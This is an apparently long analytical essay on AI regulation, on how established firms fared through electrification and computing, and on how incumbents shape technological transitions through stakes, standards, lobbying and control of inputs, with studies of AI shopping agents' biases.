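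Aviation regulators certify a design before passengers can fly in it. Engineers normally have to trace safety-critical flight software back to written requirements, which nobody can yet do for a language model. Aviation has also had the predicate problem. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a modification of a design from 1967, and flight-control software that was new to the 737 contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Aviation's practice of reporting and investigating incidents should be easier to copy, since it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole system in advance.

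In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a country's nuclear material against its declared accounts. Uranium is scarce and countable, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors could count advanced chips instead, but they couldn't tell from a count what the chips had been used for, and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed to train a model of a given ability.

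### AI laws as templates

Legislators have already begun to copy AI laws from one another. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators replace much of its text with California's. New York dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California generally allows 15 days, and added an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. Companies already subject to California's law had an obvious interest in New York adopting a similar one.

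President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators used the same threshold in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators used the threshold again in SB 53, and New York's copied it from there. The threshold was a rough proxy for dangerous ability even in 2023, and it will become a worse one as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2028, far below the threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature still has to pass them.

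### When the product is an agent

All of this regulation works best when officials can identify a product, find a firm responsible for it and inspect it before it does much harm. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make all three harder, some more than others.

The product is the hardest to define. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system already on the European market before the new dates can stay there without a new assessment until its design changes significantly. This makes sense for a machine, but an agent can start to behave very differently when a user gives it new instructions or access to a bank account, even though its design stays the same. American medical device law partly addresses this problem. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get advance approval for a plan for future changes to a device. Such a plan can cover retraining on new scans,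 but nobody can list in advance all the tasks that a general-purpose agent will take on.

Responsibility is easier to preserve, because legislators can assign it. Under the AI Act, a firm that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. Supervision is more awkward because it can be split between authorities. The European Commission's AI Office oversees an agent built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both. If a start-up builds its agent on another company's model, the Commission supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the agent. Either authority might miss a fault that arises only from the way the model and the agent work together.

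Speed weakens advance inspection the most. Under the old price-filing rules, customers and officials typically had about 30 days to object before a new price took effect. An agent that makes one purchase a second makes about 2.6 million in that time. A regulator could approve the agent once, but that approval would cover actions that nobody had examined.

Continuous supervision may therefore be a better model to copy than approval before sale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. An agency for AI could have live access to agents' records and the power to suspend an agent. It could also use AI to read all those records, whereas the ICC never managed to read all its paper filings. Officials would then have to check samples of the AI reviewers' work and decide in advance when to stop an agent that thousands of businesses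 rely on.

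## Which firms survived electrification and computing

A firm that survives a technological transition can carry its wealth, customers and founders' habits into the new economy. Economists have studied such survival mostly through American stock market records, which cover individual companies back to the 1880s.

Stock market records suggest that computing sped up the decline of older companies but did not eliminate them. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the companies listed before 1935 lost share of total market value at 2.2% a year until the early 1970s and at 3.4% a year after 1974. The first rate halves a group's share in 31 years, and the second in 20. Companies that listed in the 1920s, during electrification, were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, more than those from any other decade before the 1960s.

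### Newcomers on the stock exchange

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the start of each transition to the year the new technology reached a 1% share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computing. For electricity this is a share of the power that factories used, and for computing a share of all capital. Electrification ended around 1930, when adoption levelled off, while computing was still spreading when they wrote. New listings surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977, which fits these dates well.

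But a surge in listings might only reflect a general investment boom. To allow for this, Jovanovic and Rousseau compare two percentages:

entrant ratio = (new listings ÷ total stock market value) / (private investment ÷ total capital stock)

The ratio is new listings' share of the market's value divided by the year's investment as a share of the country's capital, so shares of 6% and 4% give a ratio of 1.5. Established firms do most ordinary investment, so a ratio above 1 suggests that newcomers played an unusually large part. The ratio was generally above 1 during electrification and reached 6.7 in 1896. It was below 1 for most of the computing era but rose towards the end.

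The early figures partly reflect the small size of the stock market at the time, when a few listings could make up a large share of it. A newly listed company also isn't necessarily new. Procter & Gamble was founded in 1837 but counts as an entrant of the electrical era because it listed in 1929.

If newcomers brought in the new technology, industries with more newcomers should have adopted more of it. Jovanovic and Rousseau found a link in the expected direction in both eras, but it was not statistically significant in either. Across 15 manufacturing industries, the share of market value in new listings would typically have been about five percentage points higher in an industry that got 90% of its power from electricity than in one that got 40%. With so few industries and so much variation among them, that difference could easily be due to chance.

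Their results for individual companies also don't fit their predictions neatly. They expected older companies to do worse in industries that later used a lot of computing, but between 1971 and 1975 age was more of an advantage in those industries than in others. The expected disadvantage appeared clearly only when they followed share prices to 1990. By then, only 981 of the 2,218 companies in the first comparison were left in the data. The rest had mostly failed, merged or left the market, so the 1990 result covers only survivors.

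A merger also looks like a disappearance in such records, even if every factory stays open, and companies that never go public don't appear at all. The main limitation is that there are very few cases. Jovanovic points out that 113 years of American data cover two industrial revolutions and only one transition between them.

### The market fall of 1973–74

In 1972 the American stock market was worth more than the country's annual GDP. By 1974 it was worth 45% of GDP, and it stayed near that level for a decade. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) argue in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* that computing caused this. They think investors had understood by early 1973 that computers would transform business and that established firms would resist adopting them. Takeovers might have forced those firms to change, but didn't do so effectively until the mid-1980s.

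A share price depends on many years of expected profits, so it can collapse while current profits stay the same. For example, a company that will earn $10 million a year forever is worth $200 million at a discount rate of 5%. If investors learn that its profits will stop after 15 years, its value immediately drops to $104 million. The companies that will take its place may still be private, or may not exist yet, so the market as a whole falls. Microsoft, for instance, started in 1975 and didn't go public until 1986.

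*Evaluating the Stock Market* (Trehan, 2000) reports Hobijn and Jovanovic's finding that companies that existed in 1972 lost about half their value relative to GDP and never fully recovered. Jovanovic adds that the shares that fell furthest were in industries that used computing heavily, and that companies traded in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996.

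This explanation requires a lot of foresight, since Intel had released its first microprocessor only in late 1971. In *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, Peralta-Alva also objects that news good enough to cause such a fall should have set off a strong economic expansion, but the economy stagnated. In the published version, Peralta-Alva (2007) combines computing with the slowdown in productivity growth that began at about the same time, and finds that the two together can account for most of the fall.

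Electrification offers little support, since Jovanovic and Rousseau found no comparable crash in the 1890s. They suggest investors may have recognised electricity's value more gradually, and firms did take decades to redesign their factories around it.

Oil seems a weak rival explanation, even though most of the fall came after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973. Industries with high energy bills didn't lose the most value, and energy was a small part of most companies' costs. Chao Wei's *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model* modeled the effect and attributed only about 2% of the fall to energy prices, largely because wages in the model also fell and offset the higher bills.

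Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2010), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, get a much larger effect by assuming that expensive oil led companies to switch to equipment that used less energy, which made their old machines obsolete and less valuable. In their model, this explains a third of the fall in companies' market value relative to the cost of replacing their assets, or over half if the model includes government subsidies for new equipment. In a draft of the same paper, Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007) report that industries whose energy costs later fell most as a share of output tended to have lost more value in the crash. The correlation was 0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in losses between industries.

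Another explanation is that investors made a mistake about inflation. Modigliani and Cohn's *Inflation, Rational Valuation and the Market* (1979) argues that investors discounted company profits at the market interest rate, which includes expected inflation, but forgot that profits tend to rise with inflation. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year after adjusting for inflation, and the interest rate is 4% plus 6% for inflation. The company is worth $250 million, but investors who discount the same $10 million at 10% will pay only $100 million. Campbell and Vuolteenaho's *Inflation Illusion and Stock Prices* (2004) found that inflation explained almost 80% of the changes over time in their measure of mispricing. Because mispricing is only one part of a share's price, this doesn't mean that inflation explained 80% of the crash.

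The inflation account doesn't require anyone in 1973 to have foreseen the personal computer, and it explains why shares stayed cheap through the 1970s and recovered as inflation came down. But it doesn't explain why computing-heavy industries suffered most. The causes probably worked together, and nobody can simply add up the estimates, because each model leaves out most of the other causes. The crash is therefore weak evidence that investors foresaw the computing transition. Older companies lost market share faster after 1974, which is better evidence that the transition hurt them.

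### Skills and complementary assets

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson's *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986) proposes a partial explanation for why some established firms survive a new technology and others fail. It studied cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers, and found that established firms usually introduced the technologies that built on their existing skills, while newcomers usually introduced those that made such skills useless.

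Saying that a firm failed because a new technology destroyed the value of its skills can be circular if the failure is the only evidence that the technology did so. This explanation also leaves out how easily the firm could acquire new skills. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two upheavals in the discovery of cancer drugs and argues that both the loss of old skills and access to new ones matter. A drug company whose chemistry skills have become obsolete is in much less trouble if it can hire the right biologists.

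David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that to make money from an invention, an inventor usually needs what he called complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and repair staff. The British company EMI launched the first commercial CT scanner in the early 1970s, but it had little experience of selling and servicing medical equipment in America. Competitors such as General Electric had plenty, and EMI had left the business by about 1980. General Electric had itself started as a new firm in the electrical era.

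Complementary assets protect an established firm only if newcomers can't easily get them elsewhere. A warehouse that anyone can rent gives its owner little advantage, whereas a network of engineers trained to repair one kind of machine may take years to copy.

Mary Tripsas tested these ideas on the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990 in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (1997). The first machines cast type from molten metal. Photographic machines followed in 1949, machines that formed letters on a cathode-ray tube in 1965, and laser machines in 1976. Each new technology made much of the existing engineering knowledge obsolete, and established firms often struggled to match the newcomers' designs. Intertype's first photographic machine, for instance, was essentially its metal-casting machine with a camera in place of the caster. Two French telephone engineers, who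 had no such machine to adapt, built theirs around a spinning disc of letters.

Even so, some established firms lasted, because they had sales and service networks and owned the typefaces that printers wanted. A newspaper couldn't easily change its typeface, and a typeface made for one company's machines didn't work on another's. Mergenthaler Linotype, which had introduced the metal-casting machine in 1886, went on to sell all three later kinds of typesetting machine.

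In the mid-1980s the software company Adobe introduced PostScript, a language for describing pages that let the same typeface work on different manufacturers' printers. Linotype licensed its typefaces to Adobe. They were still valuable, but they no longer protected Linotype's machine business by giving customers a reason to buy its machines. The typefaces survived all the changes in technology, but the machine business did not. In 2006 the typeface business passed to Monotype, the successor of an old rival.

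### IBM and the punched card

IBM is a well-known example of an established firm that survived the arrival of computers. In the early 1950s it owned about 90% of the punched-card machines that American businesses and government offices used to sort records and add up accounts. These were mechanical devices with electrical parts, and electronic computers needed different engineering. Remington Rand got ahead of IBM by delivering its UNIVAC computer to the US Census Bureau in 1951. Yet by the mid-1960s IBM had around 70% of the computer market.

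IBM survived the move to computing in large part because of its existing customers. They rented their machines instead of buying them, so IBM's sales staff visited regularly and knew how each office worked. The IBM 650, first delivered in late 1954, could read the punched cards they already kept their records on. IBM built almost 2,000 of them, at a time when most computer models sold in the dozens. Switching costs often delay a new technology, but they helped IBM because its computer let customers avoid many of them.

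IBM's customers can't fully explain its success, because Remington Rand also sold punched-card machines and had its own sales force, though its market share was much smaller. IBM had the complementary assets from the start, and it also acquired the skills it lacked. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid it to build computers for SAGE, an air-defence system, and IBM learned from this work how to manufacture reliable machines in quantity.

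Whether IBM has survived later changes depends on what counts as IBM. It launched its personal computer in 1981 and sold that business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005. Most of its revenue now comes from software and consulting. In stock-market records it is one continuous company, but very little of what it sells today resembles the punched-card equipment it sold in 1950. Its relationships with banks and governments have lasted better than its products, with the partial exception of its mainframes, which can still run programs from the 1960s.

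### Why disk-drive makers waited

Established firms may also fall behind even when they have both the skills and the assets. Makers of hard disk drives moved through five sizes of disk, from 14 inches down to 2.5, within a few decades. In a draft study, Igami (2013) counted 178 of these firms over 23 years. Only about half of the established firms moved to a newer size, and those that did were roughly two years behind the newcomers. An earlier draft, Igami (2011), estimated that established firms were 50% less likely than newcomers to make the move in any given year, after adjusting for differences such as region and type of company.

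Established firms may have had a good reason to wait before launching smaller drives, because a new drive takes sales from a company's old one. The usual explanation is instead that large companies are slow and bureaucratic. Suppose that a smaller drive would bring any company $100 million, and that launching it costs a newcomer $70 million but an established firm only $50 million. The newcomer gains $30 million. If the new drive also eliminates $60 million of the established firm's profits on larger drives, that firm loses $10 million by launching. Once newcomers have taken those $60 million anyway, the established firm would gain $50 million by launching too, or less if competition has cut prices by then.

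An established firm also has a reason to move early, since doing so may discourage others from entering. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these motives in the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers replaced one size with the other, and so how much profit each company could expect, then used the timing of launches to estimate what it cost to launch. Finally, Igami simulated the industry again with companies that ignored one motive at a time.

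Established firms had lower launch costs than newcomers and strong reasons to move first, but the threat to their existing sales held them back. That threat explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between the two groups. These results depend on the model being roughly right about what companies expected, because nobody observed their launch costs directly. They do show that a slow company may be acting rationally to protect its profits, even if it eventually disappears as a result.

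A firm could also move late and survive. Seagate led the market in 5.25-inch drives and was late with 3.5-inch ones, yet it is still one of the main manufacturers. Mergers later removed many of the others. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) describes how a dozen global manufacturers became three in 20 years.

### Old and new firms in AI

Both established companies and newcomers have gained from AI so far. Nvidia, founded in 1993, designed graphics chips that proved well suited to training AI models, so it could use its existing skills in the new technology. Its market value rose from about $360 billion at the end of 2022 to $5 trillion in October 2025. That gain was nearly seven times the combined valuation of OpenAI ($500 billion) and Anthropic ($183 billion) at the time. But the newcomers' valuations were changing quickly (Anthropic's had tripled in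 six months), so the split at that point is a poor guide to how the gains will eventually be divided.

Older companies also share in the newcomers' gains. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a stake worth around $135 billion. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic. While a newcomer is private, its success can affect the stock market only through listed companies like these, so market data will understate what newcomers have achieved, much as it would have in the 1970s.

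The established companies got these stakes partly because they had what Teece would call a complementary asset. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google already owned. In the same reorganisation, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Such competition makes a newcomer less dependent on any one supplier, but the money still goes to companies that were already large before the transition began.

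## How incumbents steer a transition

An incumbent can sometimes change what a new technology becomes, how fast it spreads and who controls it. The incumbent's wealth or power may then carry forward even if its old products and skills lose their value.

### Blocking a technology

The most direct method is to keep the technology out. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) expect resistance from "political losers", people who hold power and fear losing it. They give two reasons to doubt the common view that the people who would lose money do the blocking. First, the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, failed, as did many similar groups. Second, a group powerful enough to ban a profitable technology could usually do better by allowing it and taxing the profits, so a ban makes sense mainly if the technology would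 also take away the group's power to tax.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models a ruler who decides whether to adopt a technology and citizens who then decide whether to replace him. The technology makes citizens richer, which pleases them, but it also disrupts whatever kept the ruler in place. For example, if a ruler has 100 regiments and knows that only four of his 20 provinces might revolt, he can station 25 regiments in each of the four. If industry means that any province might revolt, he has only five regiments for each.

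The ruler compares two values:

adopting = (1 + g) × (½ + m)

blocking = ½ + k × m − g

Here *g* is the gain in output, *m* is the ruler's advantage over challengers after adopting, and *k* is how many times larger that advantage is if nothing changes. The factor after the multiplication sign in the first line and the whole of the second line are his chances of keeping power, so both must lie between 0 and 1. The table uses *g* = 10% and *k* = 3.

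| Ruler's advantage (*m*) | Keeps power if he adopts | Keeps power if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

A ruler with no advantage adopts the technology because blocking it would make citizens even more likely to replace him, and a fully secure ruler adopts it because nobody can remove him. Only a ruler between these extremes blocks, and he would still adopt a technology that raised output by 24%. That suggests rulers would rarely block transformative AI, since its gains could be much larger. But AI could also threaten their position more, and if *k* were 4, the gain would have to exceed 35% for such a ruler to adopt it.

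Railways are the main historical case. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the Habsburg Empire had 1,357 km and the vast Russian Empire 501 km. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British and, later, German landowners felt secure enough to let industry grow. The Russian and Habsburg courts felt less secure and had more to lose, because their nobles still lived off serf labour. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia began building railways on a large scale only after it lost the Crimean War, when its backwardness had become a military danger. When Acemoglu and Robinson's model includes such a threat, rulers are more willing to adopt new technology.

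The history fits less well in detail. By Acemoglu and Robinson's own account, German landowners became secure only in the 1850s, so their security can't explain the track already laid by 1850. British land rents rose in the first half of the century, so landowners there weren't yet giving up income for industry. Tsar Nicholas I, supposedly the leading example of a ruler who blocked change, ordered the line from St Petersburg to Moscow. The argument also risks being circular, because nobody has measured how secure these rulers were independently of what they did. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretation speculative. A critic complains in *Leave it to losers* (2013) that Acemoglu's models seem to lead to conflicting conclusions.

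No major government has tried to keep AI out altogether, which is what the model would predict for rival powers that fear falling behind. American voters have done more to block it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Unlike the Luddites, they had a legal way to stop construction. Companies sometimes try to block particular uses of AI. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers.

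### Buying and funding newcomers

An incumbent can also buy a share of whatever threatens it. Suppose a technology makes an incumbent's research skills obsolete but leaves its factories and sales force useful. In *Discontinuities, Competition, and Cooperation*, Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) predict that the incumbent will form an alliance with a newcomer if the law protects the newcomer's knowledge well, as drug companies did with biotech start-ups. If protection is weak, the incumbent will more likely buy the newcomer. Where new technology replaces distribution instead, incumbents tend to work together, as American television networks did with the streaming service Hulu.

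AI researchers can take much of what they know to a competitor, so this theory predicts that large companies will buy AI firms. They have effectively bought some smaller ones. In 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive. Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hire its leaders. But cloud companies took only minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, probably because buying them outright would have been very expensive and competition authorities might have objected.

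A minority stake can still give an investor influence over a company. In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, reported on Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the deals gave investors rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and could give them access to sensitive technical information. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

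An incumbent that owns a stake in a newcomer has less reason to resist it. Suppose a newcomer's success would cost an established company $10 billion. If the company owns 27% of the newcomer, it breaks even once the newcomer's value rises by about $37 billion. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, rulers block change partly because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them after they lose power. Shares are a more credible promise, as long as courts enforce property rights, which may help explain why established technology companies have mostly funded AI rather than resisted it. But shares compensate only for lost money, so they would do less to reassure someone who mainly fears losing power.

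### Controlling a scarce input

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train leading models, and when chips are scarce it can choose which customers to supply first. Its investments can also increase demand for its own products. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing that runs on Nvidia's chips in Microsoft's cloud.

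Large customers have responded by supporting other suppliers. In October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million AI chips designed by Google, and OpenAI agreed to buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's much smaller rival. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each as the two companies met certain targets. In effect AMD paid an early adopter, which is Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy for lock-in.

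Access to a good model can matter as much as access to chips. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice. Schieferdecker argues that control over the means of producing software becomes more strategically important as AI does more of the work, and sees this as a matter of sovereignty for Germany and Europe.

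Incumbents tend to lose some of this control, however. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, even though American export rules barred it from buying the best chips. Anyone could download R1, so a start-up that had lost access to an American model could use it instead.

### Setting standards

An incumbent that sets a standard early can benefit from increasing returns long after its original advantage is gone. Programmers had been writing AI software for Nvidia's CUDA platform for years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so a rival chip has to be good enough to justify rewriting that software.

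Companies are now competing to set standards for AI agents. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to data and tools, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following March. In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol over to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Giving up formal control probably made it easier for competitors to rely on the standard.

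Shopping is more contested. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a protocol in September 2025 for buying things through ChatGPT. Google published its own in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers. These protocols affect what information a shop gives an agent and who handles the payment, so the companies that write them can secure a place in future transactions. A retailer that helps to write one is also less likely to end up anonymously filling orders for someone else's chatbot.

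### Shaping law

Incumbents who shape the law can preserve an economic order even after a severe political defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, use the American South as an example. The Civil War ended slavery, but planters kept most of the land. They regained control of state governments and used violence, labour laws and voting restrictions to keep Black workers' wages low and limit their political power.

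Much of the AI industry has wanted a single federal law to override state AI rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs that set out to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money to candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

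The contest was partly between incumbents, because part of the industry funded the other side. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a network that wants tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, though its chief executive gave $1 million to the network. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) links the spending to political divisions within the industry.

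The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First backed him. He lost, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he said the spending had helped raise AI as an issue.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer), found that the industry's campaign groups did badly in the general election that November, while pro-safety groups did very well. By Hashim's count, Leading the Future entered only one competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina, and lost it. Gage counts three competitive races, all of which the group lost.

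This is evidence against assuming that industry money decides the outcome, but it doesn't isolate the effect of money. Gage puts total spending by industry groups at $27.9 million, against $44.4 million by pro-safety groups and populist critics of the industry, so the side that spent more did better. Democrats also won by wide margins nationally. Public First supported candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered more than its money. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

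A campaign group's success rate is a poor guide to its influence, because the group can raise it by backing safe candidates. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI groups took as a model, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). White thinks much of the influence of such groups comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which a visible defeat reduces. Their support can also become a liability for a candidate. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, describes a North Carolina Republican who lost after an advertisement attacked the candidate for having an AI super PAC's backing.

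Incumbents can also look for a friendlier decision-maker. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't abolish those laws by itself, but it gave the industry part of what Congress had refused.

### Governments as incumbents

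Governments also have positions to protect, and can use all the same methods. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. It has also restricted exports of advanced chips to keep its lead over China. In 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and promoting Chinese chips. Withholding an input gives the other side a reason to develop its own supply, which can weaken the control that withholding depends on.

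China's approach to AI resembles Japan's approach to industrialisation after 1868, as Acemoglu and Robinson describe it. Japan's rulers industrialised quickly in response to foreign threats, but they strengthened the central state and left much of industry to a few families close to the government. China likewise promotes AI while requiring public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If these rules work, AI will help preserve the existing political order.

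Democratic governments also put pressure on developers. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, so the department declared it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. A government that buys a lot of AI can try to influence how the AI behaves without passing a law.

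### When AI agents do the buying

Customers' habits often protect an established firm. If people delegate their shopping to AI agents, that protection will depend on how the agents choose.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested how agents running on several AI models choose products in a mock online shop, by varying the products' prices, ratings, labels and positions on the page. The agents preferred products with lower prices, higher ratings and more ratings. The preference for more ratings helps established products, which have had longer to collect them. But the agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored, which makes a large advertising budget less useful.

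A product's position had a large effect, but the effect differed between models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and products' market shares changed substantially. A seller could lose customers overnight without any change in its product or in what people wanted. Rewriting product descriptions to appeal to agents also raised market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, and a small seller can do this as easily as a large one.

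Agents may also favour whoever answers first. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI customers asked AI businesses for offers. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. This helps firms that already have quick automated systems, though the advantage should shrink as such systems become cheap.

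There is less evidence about brand names. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, found that language models tended to associate global brands with positive words and local brands with less favourable ones. Telling a model a brand's country of origin could shift these associations in favour of local brands. However, the associations don't show whether a model would buy a brand when a cheaper product was available.

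If position matters most, the platform that arranges the page may benefit most. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models such a market. In its scoring formula, the best position adds 1.30 points to a product's appeal, while differences in quality and price span only about 0.15. A better, cheaper product could make up only about a ninth of that advantage. The paper assumes these values based on earlier experiments, so the result shows what a strong position bias would do but doesn't measure the bias in real shops. A platform could lose this power if an AI agent compared several shops or sorted the products itself.

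Negotiation between AI agents could favour whoever has the better agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI buyers and sellers bargain with each other and found that results differed considerably between models. Some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. If better agents cost more, richer parties could gain a little in every transaction, even without special influence over the market.

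### Cheaper expertise for both sides

Incumbents have always needed staff to carry out their plans, and staff sometimes refuse. In 2018 employee protests led Google not to renew a contract for analysing military drone footage. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. If AI systems did most of the work, an incumbent could ignore such objections more easily. A ruler could also use AI to find out which provinces were restless, and so would have less to fear from the disruption a new technology brings.

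Challengers gain too, because AI gives them legal, technical and political advice they couldn't previously afford. How much this helps them depends on how the benefits scale. Suppose an incumbent has 50 experts and a challenger has two. If AI gives each the equivalent of another 50, the incumbent's advantage falls from 25:1 to less than 2:1. If AI instead makes every expert ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 25:1. And if results depend mainly on how much computing power each side can buy, the incumbent's advantage could grow.

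Cheap expertise should therefore help challengers most with tasks where more computing soon stops improving the result, such as understanding a regulation or preparing a routine complaint. It should help them less in a long contest, such as a patent war or a search for weaknesses in a rival's software, where the richer side can keep running more agents. Challengers are also vulnerable if they rent their expertise from the incumbents they oppose. A good open-weight model reduces that risk, because its developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

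## Habits, professions and bureaucracies

A way of working can last because the staff know how to do it and have reasons not to stop. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm keeps much of its knowledge in routines, which employees preserve mainly by using them. When employees leave, unwritten knowledge can go with them. In the 2000s the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads tried to make more of a secret material called Fogbank. It had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who had made Fogbank was gone. Engineers repeated the old process as well as they could, but the product was wrong. Modern purification was removing an impurity from one of the ingredients. The engineers eventually found that Fogbank needed this impurity, which the original workers hadn't known either.

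A routine can also outlive its purpose. The historian Elting Morison told a story, which may not be true, about a British gun crew early in the Second World War. Just before each shot, two of the men stood to attention for a few seconds, and nobody knew why until an old colonel realised that the two men would once have been holding the horses. The army had long since replaced the horses with trucks, but each crew had learned the drill from the one before.

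Training passes on professional habits, and licensing laws stop anyone without the training from competing. About a fifth of American workers hold a government licence for their job.

Career incentives can also lead people to resist change. Suppose a new system costs an employee the equivalent of $10,000 in effort and lost status, then earns them an extra $2,000 a year. They would break even after five years, so someone retiring in three has reason to resist the system even if the firm would gain. Officials risk blame if a new procedure fails, but they are seldom blamed for the ordinary delays of an old one.

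### Factories built for steam

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, usually near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners often put the machines on several floors close to the engine, in buildings strong enough to hold the shafts. The shaft's position determined where each machine went, so materials often had to travel back and forth.

Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but steam still provided about 80% of the power capacity in American factories around 1900 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Electricity's share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. David used this history in *Computer and Dynamo* to suggest why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity.

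At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts in place. Later they used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

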